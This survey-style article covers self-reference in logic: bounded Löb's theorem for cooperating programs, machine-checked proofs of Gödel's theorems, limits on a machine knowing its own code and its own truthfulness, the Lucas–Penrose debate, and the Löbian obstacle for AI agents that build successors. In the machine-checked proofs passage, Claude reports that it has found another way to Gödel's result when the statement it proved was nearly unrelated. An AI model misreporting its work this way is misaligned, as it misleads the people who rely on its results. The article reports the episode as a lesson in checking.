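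FairBot may have to search forever, so no one could use it in practice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies to a program that searches only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of this program cooperate when k is large enough. A single proof of sufficient length is enough despite the circularity, so the programs do not need an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

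Nobody has worked out exactly how large k must be. Levine asks, as an open problem, how long the shortest proof of P can be when □P → P has a k-symbol proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell ask for a full set of laws like D1, D2 and D3 that track proof lengths.

The reasoning can also lead to defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse program, which defects if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. For large k, two copies of this program both defect, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged.

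Duclaux and colleagues then worked out what happens when the reverse program plays against the bounded FairBot with the same limit k. In their proof system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs choose opposite actions. No program can exploit the bounded FairBot, so it defects and the reverse program cooperates.

Consistency also matters in these bounded games. For each number n, the proof system can prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. But a program can find and use this fact only if the proof fits within the program's limit. Duclaux and colleagues found that several matches depend on whether a proof of about n symbols exists, which nobody knows.

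### Proofs checked by machine

Published proofs of Gödel's second theorem often skip many of the steps needed to prove D3. A proof checker such as Lean or Agda requires every step, so logicians have used these programs to fill in the missing ones.

A machine-checked proof of Gödel's first theorem, which says that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted, does not by itself prove the second. O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* explains that if he had proved the first theorem inside Peano arithmetic (PA), a mechanical conversion would have shown that PA can prove that this proof exists, and the second theorem would have followed. But he proved the first theorem in Coq (now Rocq), a much stronger system, and a proof in Coq does not show that PA can prove the same theorem.

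Paulson produced the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem and found gaps and errors in the literature in the process. He used a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic, which made coding formulas easier. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster studied Löb's theorem for PA and stressed that it does not apply to many provability predicates.

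Saitou and Noguchi completed a Lean proof of the second theorem in September 2024 and published their report in 2026. Their proof applies directly to theories of arithmetic. They first proved Gödel's and Löb's theorems from D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma, and then showed that the standard provability predicate satisfies these three conditions. To avoid writing out long formal proofs inside IΣ₁, they showed that the required statements hold in every structure that satisfies its axioms. Gödel's earlier completeness theorem implies that such statements are provable in IΣ₁. AI wrote none of the code for their main results.

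In *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026), by contrast, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole proof in Agda. The theory was a weak form of arithmetic without "for every" or "there is". Coquand first let Claude work alone from a paper that, unknown to him, contained a false theorem. After several days, Claude could not prove that theorem but reported that it had found another way to reach Gödel's result. The statement it had actually proved had almost nothing to do with Gödel's.

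A second failure followed when Coquand switched to lecture notes from 1963. These describe a verifier, a function that takes the code of a proof and returns the code of the sentence proved. Under the specification in the notes, the verifier had to give the right answer for every real proof, but it could also return sentences that have no proof. From this specification, Claude found a very short proof of "if the theory proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1".

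This is too easy because a verifier could handle all real proofs correctly but also return 0 = 1 for some number that codes no proof. The theory can prove by calculation that the verifier does this. The "consistency" statement is that the verifier never returns 0 = 1, so a theory that proved it would contradict itself. The resulting theorem has the same form as Gödel's, but it is about a faulty verifier, not provability. As with the formula "x is the code of a sentence", the proof is correct but uses the wrong predicate, so it doesn't show anything about consistency.

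The final version fixes the verifier so that it returns the harmless sentence 0 = 0 for any number that does not code a proof. Claude then completed a proof of the real theorem in about 50,000 lines, with no unproved assumptions. Coquand wrote none of the code but supplied key ideas, including a method for handling assumptions and a fact that had to be proved by induction inside the theory. He concluded that people need to independently check the results a system like this reports.

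*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) reports that Claude also formalised a different proof of the second incompleteness theorem, due to Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz. This proof relies on Gregory Chaitin's theorem about short programs instead of a sentence about its own provability. By Chaitin's theorem, if the limit on program length is large enough, a consistent theory cannot prove, for any particular number, that no program within the limit outputs it.

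If there are N programs within the limit, they cannot output all N + 1 numbers from 0 to N, so at least one number has no short program. Suppose T proves its own consistency. If every number from 1 to N had a short program, T could verify this by running the programs, and conclude that 0 has none. By Chaitin's theorem, T would then be inconsistent. Since T proves that it is consistent, it can conclude that some number from 1 to N has no short program. Repeating the argument excludes 1, then 2, and so on, until no numbers are left and T has proved 0 = 1. Coquand compares this to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to make a difference. Each step here is valid, but relies on T's proof of its own consistency.

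AI agents built on Claude also wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues on cooperating programs. Lean checks every proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote it. But Lean cannot check whether the definitions of provability, proof length and the programs capture their intended meanings. Duclaux and colleagues themselves designed the definitions and theorem statements, and they added only ten definitions to the existing library so that a reader can check them by hand.

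## The view that a machine can know its code or its truthfulness, but not both

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern proof, and a proof can start from false axioms. Knowledge seems stronger than proof, because nobody can know something false. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt showed that if an idealised machine knows that everything it knows is true, it cannot also know its own code. Later work showed that a machine can have either piece of self-knowledge without the other.

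### What a knowing machine knows

Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short version of the result. The paper considers a machine that prints, one by one, all the sentences it knows. "The machine knows φ" means only that φ appears somewhere on the list, so the machine need not be conscious. The sentences are in the language of PA, extended with a symbol K for "I know that". For example, the list might contain both 1 + 1 = 2 and K(1 + 1 = 2).

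A machine is factive if everything on its list is true, which means that K(φ) → φ holds for every sentence φ, so a machine that lists nothing is factive. A machine that lists every sentence isn't factive, because its list includes 0 = 1. A machine that lists exactly what PA proves is factive if PA is sound, but it doesn't know that it is factive, because its list lacks sentences such as "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".

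Alexander is interested in machines that know more than this, and requires five things of them:

1. Logic: K(φ) for every logical truth φ.
2. Inference: K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)).
3. Arithmetic: K(φ) for every axiom φ of PA.
4. Closure: the machine knows items 1 to 3 about itself.
5. Factivity: K(φ) → φ.

Closure does not cover factivity, so these axioms make the machine factive without making it know that it is. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's axioms in effect had closure and factivity in the opposite order. Reinhardt's machines therefore knew they were factive, although he never stated this as a separate assumption.

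A machine knows that it is factive if K(K(φ) → φ) holds for every φ. It knows its code if there is a number e such that K(K(φ) ↔ program e lists φ) holds for every φ, where "program e lists φ" is an ordinary statement of arithmetic about e and the code of φ.

### The contradiction

Suppose a machine satisfies the five axioms, knows that it is factive, and knows that its code is e. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence N equivalent to "program e never lists N". Every statement in the table is true, and the machine knows each one.

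| Line | Statement | Why it is true | Why the machine knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N ↔ program e never lists N | diagonal lemma | it knows arithmetic |
| 2 | K(N) ↔ program e lists N | e is the machine's code | it knows its code |
| 3 | K(N) → N | the machine is factive | it knows that it is factive (*) |
| 4 | N | lines 1 to 3 | it knows logic and draws inferences |

To get line 4, suppose N is false. Then program e lists N (line 1), so the machine knows N (line 2), and therefore N is true (line 3). This contradicts the assumption, so N cannot be false.

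Because the machine can follow the same reasoning, it knows N. By line 2, program e then lists N, and by line 1, N is false. This contradicts line 4.

The proof uses knowledge of factivity only at the entry marked (*). Without that knowledge, an outsider can still show that N is true, but the machine never lists N, and no contradiction follows. Without knowledge of its code, the machine cannot connect K(N) with what program e lists, so it cannot derive N either.

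### Two machines that are possible

We can build a machine that knows it is factive by having it list everything that follows from the five axioms and the axioms of PA. Factivity is one of the five, so the list includes K(φ) → φ for every φ. The hard part is showing that the list contains only truths, since some of its sentences are about the truth of the list itself.

Alexander solves this with a streamlined version of proofs by Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Carlson. He gives K a narrower meaning, on which K(φ) holds if φ follows from the axioms and is true. This isn't circular, because φ is shorter than K(φ) and we can settle the shorter sentences first. All the axioms hold on this reading, so everything that follows from them is true. Requiring φ to be true therefore excludes nothing, and K(φ) holds exactly when φ is on the list.

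This machine knows that it does not know 0 = 1. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, whose proof relies on the diagonal lemma. The lemma applies to □ because □ is a formula about numbers. But K attaches to a sentence, not to the sentence's code, so the lemma does not produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence".

Gödel's theorem still applies to the theory behind the list. If e is the machine's program, the machine knows "I do not know that 0 = 1" but not the arithmetical sentence "program e never lists 0 = 1". Both statements are true and concern the same list, but the machine would need to know its code to infer the second from the first.

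The machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness therefore depends on a restriction in its language. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) notes that if K applied to codes, as □ does, the usual axioms for K would be inconsistent under fairly general conditions. He credits this result to Gödel, Richard Montague and others.

A machine that knows it is factive can also know that it is a machine. Reinhardt conjectured this and Carlson proved it in 2000. For every formula φ(x), the machine can know that some program lists exactly the numbers n for which it knows φ(n). But it cannot know which program produces its knowledge as a whole. Similarly, someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery has won without knowing which one.

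*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty of Carlson's proof to the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness. Alexander's *Self-referential theories* (2020) explains a version of the method that labels K with ordinals, which continue the natural numbers into the infinite. K with label α covers only what follows from axioms whose labels are all below α. The claims at each level are therefore only about lower levels, and we can establish their truth one level at a time. We can then use a theorem about ordinals to replace high labels in a proof with lower ones, and finally erase the labels.

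Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2018) constructs a machine with the other kind of self-knowledge. The main steps are as follows.

1. For each number e, form a theory Tₑ. It contains PA, the axioms about K except factivity, and the statement "K(φ) ↔ program e lists φ" for every φ. It also contains each of these axioms with K in front.
2. Some program lists everything that follows from Tₑ, and we can compute its code from e. For an arbitrary e, this program need not list the same sentences as program e.
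3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an e for which the two programs list the same sentences. Choose this e, and let the machine know exactly what follows from Tₑ.

The machine's claim that its code is e is then correct. The other axioms of Tₑ are also true, so everything on the list is true and the machine is factive.

We can prove that this machine is factive, but the machine cannot know this. It knows that K(φ) is equivalent to a statement about program e, so K now behaves like □ and Löb's theorem applies. The machine therefore knows "if I know φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already knows. In particular, it does not know line 3 of the table.

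### Are minds machines?

Philosophers were arguing about a related question before Reinhardt's work. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. Every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove but we can see is true. Adding this sentence to the machine's axioms, or even adding a rule that generates such sentences forever, gives a new machine with its own Gödel sentence.

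We have to know that the machine is consistent to see that its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas recognised this and argued that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency. People do contradict themselves, but he regarded these contradictions as mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. A really inconsistent system would assert anything at all.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). He tried to reconstruct Lucas's argument as an explicit derivation, and found that it needs three assumptions about some program e:

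- Program e lists everything that follows from what I can prove.
- I can prove that its list includes basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything on its list follows from what I can prove.

Together these lead to a contradiction, so at least one is false. But the first may still be true. Perhaps I am a machine and cannot find out which one. Benacerraf also pointed out that writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires its program, which watching its output may not reveal. Even if someone handed me my own program without telling me whose it was, I could not prove both of the required facts about it.

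In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas answered that he had offered a way to refute any particular machine a mechanist puts forward, not a direct proof that minds are more than machines. He also objected that if we cannot say what kind of machine we are, mechanism loses all its content.

Lucas's method challenges anyone who claims to know what the mind's program is and that it is sound. But the mere claim that such a program exists still has consequences. Gödel argued in 1951 that if the human mind is equivalent to a machine in mathematics, then there are truths of arithmetic that no human being could ever prove, because a machine that lists only truths cannot list them all. He believed that the mind is not a machine, but he thought he had established only that either the mind is not a machine or such unprovable truths exist.

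Koellner made the dispute precise using Reinhardt's axioms for K together with standard axioms for truth. He distinguishes three claims:

| Claim | Status under these axioms |
|---|---|
| The idealised mind is equivalent to some machine | consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine | consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine to which the idealised mind knows it is equivalent | inconsistent (Reinhardt) |

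Lucas needs to refute the claim in the top row, but these axioms refute only the one in the bottom row. His conclusion therefore requires further assumptions.

One such assumption would be that an ideal mind can always tell whether a machine is consistent. Koellner shows how strong this assumption is with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unresolved when he wrote. PA with the hypothesis added as an axiom is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, so a mind would have to settle the hypothesis to tell whether this one theory is consistent. No machine can decide the consistency of every theory, so anyone who assumes that the mind can do so is already assuming what Lucas wanted to prove.

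The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books from 1989 and 1994. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts Penrose's conclusion that no algorithm we could know to be sound captures our reasoning. But an algorithm that we cannot know to be sound might capture it. Penrose replied that we could check the algorithm's axioms and rules one by one. Chalmers objects that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, with no short list of axioms and rules to check.

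Penrose's 1994 book also contains an argument that Chalmers takes more seriously. Suppose I know that I am the system F. I also know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound and remains sound when we add the true statement "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But I am now the larger system, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures my reasoning.

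Chalmers thinks the faulty premise is that I know I am sound. He shows that even being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. His proof is essentially that of Gödel's second theorem, with "I believe" in place of "it is provable". Benacerraf had found a similar contradiction in an appendix to his reply to Lucas. It uses a sentence that amounts to "I cannot prove this sentence". If everything I can prove is true, then I cannot prove that sentence. But this reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, which contradicts the conclusion that I cannot prove it.

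Belief and proof in these derivations apply to the codes of sentences, but Reinhardt's K does not, which is why a machine can consistently know that it is factive. The argument against mechanism fails in both settings. Self-trust that applies to codes produces a contradiction for any reasoner with basic logic and arithmetic, mechanical or not. Self-trust expressed with K is consistent, but it lets the reasoner derive its own Gödel sentence only if the reasoner knows its program.

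Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) examines Penrose's later argument in a system called DTK, where truth and provability can apply to sentences that mention truth and provability. DTK also proves Gödel's either-or conclusion. Artemov rejects an earlier step of the argument because he thinks PA can verify its own consistency case by case.

### How ideal the knower has to be

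No actual machine or person knows every logical truth, since most logical truths, as Koellner observes, contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. Koellner has doubts about assuming a knower who knows them all, but he accepts the idealisation because it makes Lucas's task easier. Benacerraf distinguished what a person can prove from everything that logically follows from it, since some deductions may be too long for anyone to follow.

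Reinhardt's contradiction requires far less than complete knowledge of logic. A machine that knows lines 1 to 3 of the table only has to take the short step of inferring line 4. It could have both kinds of self-knowledge if it never made that inference. But the list includes everything the machine will ever print, so merely delaying the inference would not avoid the contradiction.

We might avoid the inference by designing a machine that refuses to draw conclusions that would lead it into contradiction. Lucas considered such machines and thought them irrational, because they would accept a rule in one argument and reject it in another merely to avoid contradiction. His objection is reasonable if the machine is meant to model good reasoning, but it doesn't show that such a machine can't be built.

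Perfect factivity is a stronger idealisation. The theorem does not apply to a machine that lists even one false sentence, and both people and programs make mistakes. A machine that makes mistakes is not factive, so it cannot know that it is factive.

The theorem also assumes that the machine produces its list without outside interference. Suppose a machine knows that it is factive, and an engineer correctly tells it that its program is e. If the machine accepts this, its list grows, so e is no longer its program and "my program is e" becomes false. But e was the earlier machine's program, and the enlarged machine can consistently know both that code and the earlier machine's truthfulness. Chalmers makes a related point about people who study their own brains. If our reasoning is a system F, we might learn from observation that F is consistent, but we would then be using more than F.

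### Several machines

Alexander's *Self-referential theories* extends these results to infinitely many theories that can refer to one another. Each theory can be thought of as a machine's list. He arranges the machines in a well-founded order, in which no chain of machines goes down forever. Each machine can then know every machine's exact code, including its own, and know that all the machines below it are truthful. In another arrangement, each machine knows that it and those below it are truthful. It knows that every machine has some code, but knows the exact codes only of those below it.

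The limit also applies to pairs of machines. If A and B each know both codes, they cannot also each know that the other is truthful.

1. B knows "if A knows φ, then φ", so this sentence is on B's list.
2. A knows B's code, so it can run B's program and confirm that the sentence is on the list.
3. A knows that B is truthful, so it concludes "if A knows φ, then φ".

This works for every φ, so A knows that it is truthful. Since A also knows its own code, Reinhardt's contradiction follows.

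An endless chain in which each machine vouches for the next contains no such circle. Alexander proved that such a chain is still impossible if the machines also know some basic facts about computable ordinals. Without that requirement, chains are possible for some orders, although his proof does not construct one.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a reason for the difference. It assigns each machine an ordinal as a measure of its intelligence. If a machine with basic knowledge of ordinals knows both the code and the truthfulness of another such machine, it must have the larger ordinal. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a chain in which each machine knows the code and truthfulness of the next must end. No machine can have a larger ordinal than itself, so none of these machines can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. *AGI and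 the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) points out that a truthful machine that knows its own code can therefore print an exact copy of itself but cannot know that the copy is truthful.

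## The view that the limit blocks agents that build successors

An agent that acts only when it has a proof may be unable to build another agent like itself if a truthful machine that knows its own code cannot know that a copy of itself is truthful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this argument in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent can approve the construction of an agent of its own kind, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for tiling agents that rely on proof.

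### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose agent A manages a reservoir, and its goal G is that the reservoir never overflows. A has a theory T, which covers arithmetic, computer programs and the workings of the dam. A takes an action only after finding a proof in T that G holds if A takes that action.

A considers building a successor, B, which has better rain gauges and finds proofs faster. B follows the same rule, using a theory T′. B will always have at least one permitted action, because opening every gate is provably safe. That wastes water, though, and B is meant to find better actions. A cannot predict B's actions, because they depend on rainfall not yet measured and on proofs A has not found.

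To build B, A needs a proof in T of "if I build B, then G". The natural argument runs as follows.

1. If A builds B, then B will take some action c.
2. B takes an action only if it has a proof, so T′ proves "if B takes c, then G".
3. Therefore, if B takes c, then G.
4. B does take c, so G.

A can establish the first two lines by inspecting B's code. The third requires the reflection principle for T′: if T′ proves "if B takes c, then G", then this conditional is true. Since A doesn't know which action B will take, it needs an instance of reflection for every action open to B.

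Suppose T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for c only if it already proves "if B takes c, then G". So A would need to have proved this in advance for every action, including keeping all the gates shut during a flood. A also cannot show that B will never keep the gates shut, because the only thing that stops B is the lack of a proof in favor of doing so, and a consistent theory cannot prove any given sentence unprovable in that theory.

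This is odd, because A already relies on T for everything it does and can prove that B will follow T exactly. If B showed A a proof that a certain gate setting was safe, A could check the proof line by line and accept the conclusion. The obstacle arises only for proofs that A has not seen.

A less demanding rule leads to the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default plan, such as doing nothing, and a clever but unreliable component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggestion's expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself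 when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

To approve such a successor, the agent must prove that the successor will never choose anything worse than its own default. The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof, so the argument again needs reflection. If the agent's theory proved the required instances of reflection for itself, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that nothing the successor could do is worse than its default. Fallenstein and Soares's agent can be uncertain about the weather, since its expected utilities already include probabilities. Uncertainty about the world therefore does not remove the obstacle if the agent still needs a proof about its successor's reasoning.

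### Successors too capable to predict

A could avoid reflection by working out what B would do in every situation and checking each action itself. But then B would be no smarter than A, as the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this observation the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict the behavior of anything smarter than themselves. The agenda comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares worked.

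In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares use the title phrase for an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives a similar example from chess, the computer Deep Blue, which played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to think it would try to win. In the reservoir example, A has to reason about B in the same abstract way, so its argument must cover every action B might take.

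Few people expect real agents to require a proof for every action. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper, calls this unlikely but describes formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning. The usual model of a rational agent, which calculates the expected utility of each action, does not satisfy the Vingean principle. The research agenda adds that engineers use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that an agent might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself.

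The agenda also describes the argument that such an agent would ideally be able to make: my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, and so my successor's reasoning is sound. A can prove the first premise, which is a matter of self-description, but T cannot prove the second.

### A chain that runs out

A can approve B if B's theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be a theory such as PA with the facts about the dam added. Let T₁ be T₀ plus reflection for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus reflection for T₁, and let T₃ be T₂ plus reflection for T₂. If the first agent uses T₃, the chain goes like this:

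| Agent | Its theory | Theories it can prove sound | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂, T₁, T₀ | one that uses T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁, T₀ | one that uses T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ | one that uses T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | none of these | none |

The first agent doesn't need a separate argument about the third and fourth, because building the third agent is one of the actions the second might take, and reflection for T₂ covers all of those actions. But the chain ends after three successors. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the first agent starts with T₇ and can justify seven rewrites.

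Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end. An agent could use a theory that includes every Tₙ, and so proves all of them sound, but its successor would have to use a particular one, such as T₁₀₀₀, and would then have a thousand generations left. Labelling the theories with larger infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each generation is also weaker at mathematics than the one before, although successors were meant to be improvements. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ itself cannot prove. If T₀ is PA, the last agent cannot make the check that PrudentBot makes before cooperating, because that check needs PA plus Con(PA).

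### Leaving the task to the next agent

Giving an agent the missing axioms makes its theory inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write down such a theory, which includes reflection for itself, and an agent using it could approve exact copies of itself forever. Fallenstein and Soares use an example that doesn't depend on the details of formal logic to show what can go wrong.

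In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave the choice to the next day. It reasons as follows: "If I don't press the button today, then tomorrow I will either press it or have a proof that it will be pressed later. If I have a proof, it will be pressed. So it will be pressed in either case, and I don't need to press it today." The agent reasons the same way every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

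The agent's mistake is to assume, before seeing tomorrow's proof, that the proof will be right. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot assume this, so it finds no proof that it can safely wait, and it presses the button. On this view, the Löbian obstacle is how set theory avoids the paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any solution to the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

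The finite chain passes this test. An agent that uses T₃ can leave the button to one that uses T₂, which can leave it to one that uses T₁, which can leave it to one that uses T₀. The last agent has no proof that anyone else will press the button, so it does so itself on the fourth day.

### Chains that never run out

In an endless chain, T₀ could include reflection for T₁, T₁ for T₂, and so on, so that no theory is directly given reflection for itself. But if all the theories follow the same pattern, adding 1 to every index in a proof in T₀ turns it into a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it can also prove that any statement about the dam provable in T₀ is provable in T₁, and therefore true. T₀ thus proves reflection for itself, which makes it inconsistent.

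Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to stop proofs from moving up the chain. They gave Tₙ reflection for Tₙ₊₁ on the condition that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and each Tₙ can prove its own case by calculation, so every agent can approve the next. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for all numbers, so it cannot prove that raising the indices always works.

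If we added to T₀ the statement that the condition always holds, the resulting theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. T₀ therefore refutes the statement, which means it proves that set theory is inconsistent. An agent that reasons with T₀ could approve successors forever, but it would hold this false belief about set theory.

Every endless chain of this kind has a similar defect. In a note from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which they called the Procrastination Theorem. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models. The button example shows why. Agent n uses the nth theory, Tₙ, and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will.

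1. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so it proves that some agent after n presses the button.
3. Agent n therefore leaves the button alone.
4. This holds for every n, so nobody presses it.

Each theory proves that some numbered agent presses the button, but no agent ever presses it. Like the toy theory in which some number is its own successor, these theories can hold only in structures with objects beyond the ordinary numbers.

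The theorem assumes that each theory proves the next one sound for all sentences. Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories, all true of the ordinary numbers, in which each proves the next sound only for sentences stating that a checkable condition holds at every time. "The reservoir never overflows" qualifies if a computer can simulate the dam, because any overflow would happen on a definite day. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no finite number of days without a press would refute it. The series can therefore support agents whose goal is to avoid a disaster, but not agents whose goal is to get something done at an unspecified time.

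Fallenstein and Soares extended this method to agents that value earlier results more than later ones. Suppose a result is worth half as much for each day it is delayed. After enough days, all later results together are worth very little, so the agent can compare two plans by calculating their values up to some day and putting a limit on how much the rest could be worth. The statement that one plan is at least as good as another then takes the required form, as a claim that every such comparison holds. Such an agent also has a reason not to delay pressing the button, since each day's delay halves the value.

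### One theory with an unknown number

In the chains so far, each agent uses a different theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second method, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same one. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and a new axiom for every formula φ: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

In a simplified version of the reservoir example, each agent acts only if it can prove that its action will prevent an overflow for the next κ days. Suppose it takes A one day to build B, and A can prove that there will be no overflow on that day.

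1. If κ is 0, there are no days to cover, so building B meets the condition.
2. If κ is greater than 0, B's proof promises κ days without an overflow, and the new axiom lets A conclude that there will be at least κ − 1.
3. Adding the day of building gives κ days, which is what A has to prove.

If κ is 3, for example, A relies on B for two days and on its own proof for one. B can use the same argument to approve its own successor, with the same theory and κ, so the chain never has to end.

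The theory is consistent, because κ can be any natural number. If κ is 0, the new axioms don't apply. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number n, then everything that follows from them is true for n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms can be true for every value of κ.

*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an online post, quotes a reply to the worry that the agents will eventually find out that κ is too small to continue. According to the reply, an agent using this method never discovers anything about κ and can always build a successor. But it is hard to say what κ means to the agent. Each agent proves that the reservoir is safe for κ days but cannot prove that κ is at least 1. We can see from outside that κ could be as large as we like, but the agent's own proofs do not show this.

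### Weaver's paradoxes

The obstacle can arise even when an agent builds no successor that acts on its own. Weaver (2013) considers a machine that may take an action once it has proved a sentence P in its theory T. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, he describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which the machine seems to have good reason to act but is not allowed to.

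| Weaver's name | What the machine knows | What it cannot infer |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | An assistant that uses T has proved P | P |
| Reflective trust | It could produce a proof of P itself, but the proof is too long to write out | P |
| Reflectively coherent trust | P(n) is provable for every number n | P(n) is true for every number n |
| Disjunctive trust | Either P is true or P is provable | P |

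With an assistant, the machine can request the full proof and check it, although it has already established what the result will be. We could make this check unnecessary by allowing the machine to act on "P is provable" as well as on P. This would also work when the proof is too long to write out, but not in the other two situations.

The step from "every case is provable" to "every case is true" can't be added in general. Let P(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that P(n) is provable for every n. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation proves P(n), and if it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(n). But the statement that P(n) is true for every n is Con(T), which T cannot prove.

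We also cannot tell the machine to ignore the words "it is provable that". PA proves that if Con(PA) is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

Weaver's solution uses the idea of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not this takes the form of a proof in a particular theory. He adds a predicate for assertibility to T, with axioms that include the following:

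- If P, then P is assertible.
- If P and "if P, then Q" are both assertible, so is Q.
- If P(n) is assertible for every n, then "P(n) for every n" is assertible.
- The main axioms of the enlarged theory are assertible.

He leaves out the principle "if P is assertible, then P" because it would make the system inconsistent. He also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems, and even its own consistency, are assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because the theory still cannot prove that it is consistent.

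Weaver then adds a rule that whenever P would permit an action, "P is assertible" permits it too. This rule covers all four situations. For example, if either P is true or P is provable, then P is assertible in both cases, so the machine may act.

The rule lets the machine act as if its theory were sound without proving that it is, so the machine's designers have to choose a theory that really is sound. Weaver shows that if T is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency is not enough. If we start with Solovay's theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, so the machine may take any action that some sentence would permit.

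Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the first machine has to vouch in advance for every decision the successor might make. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to have the successor only look for proofs and report what it finds, like the assistant, and let the first machine decide what to do.

For successors that do act, he offers a method that uses a series of unspecified numbers, κ₁, κ₂ and so on, each 1 greater than the next. The first agent must prove that its action will make "the goal is achieved" true when preceded by κ₁ repetitions of "it is assertible that". The second agent needs only κ₂ repetitions. From the second agent's proof, the first agent can conclude only that the result is assertible, which adds one repetition and brings the total to κ₁.

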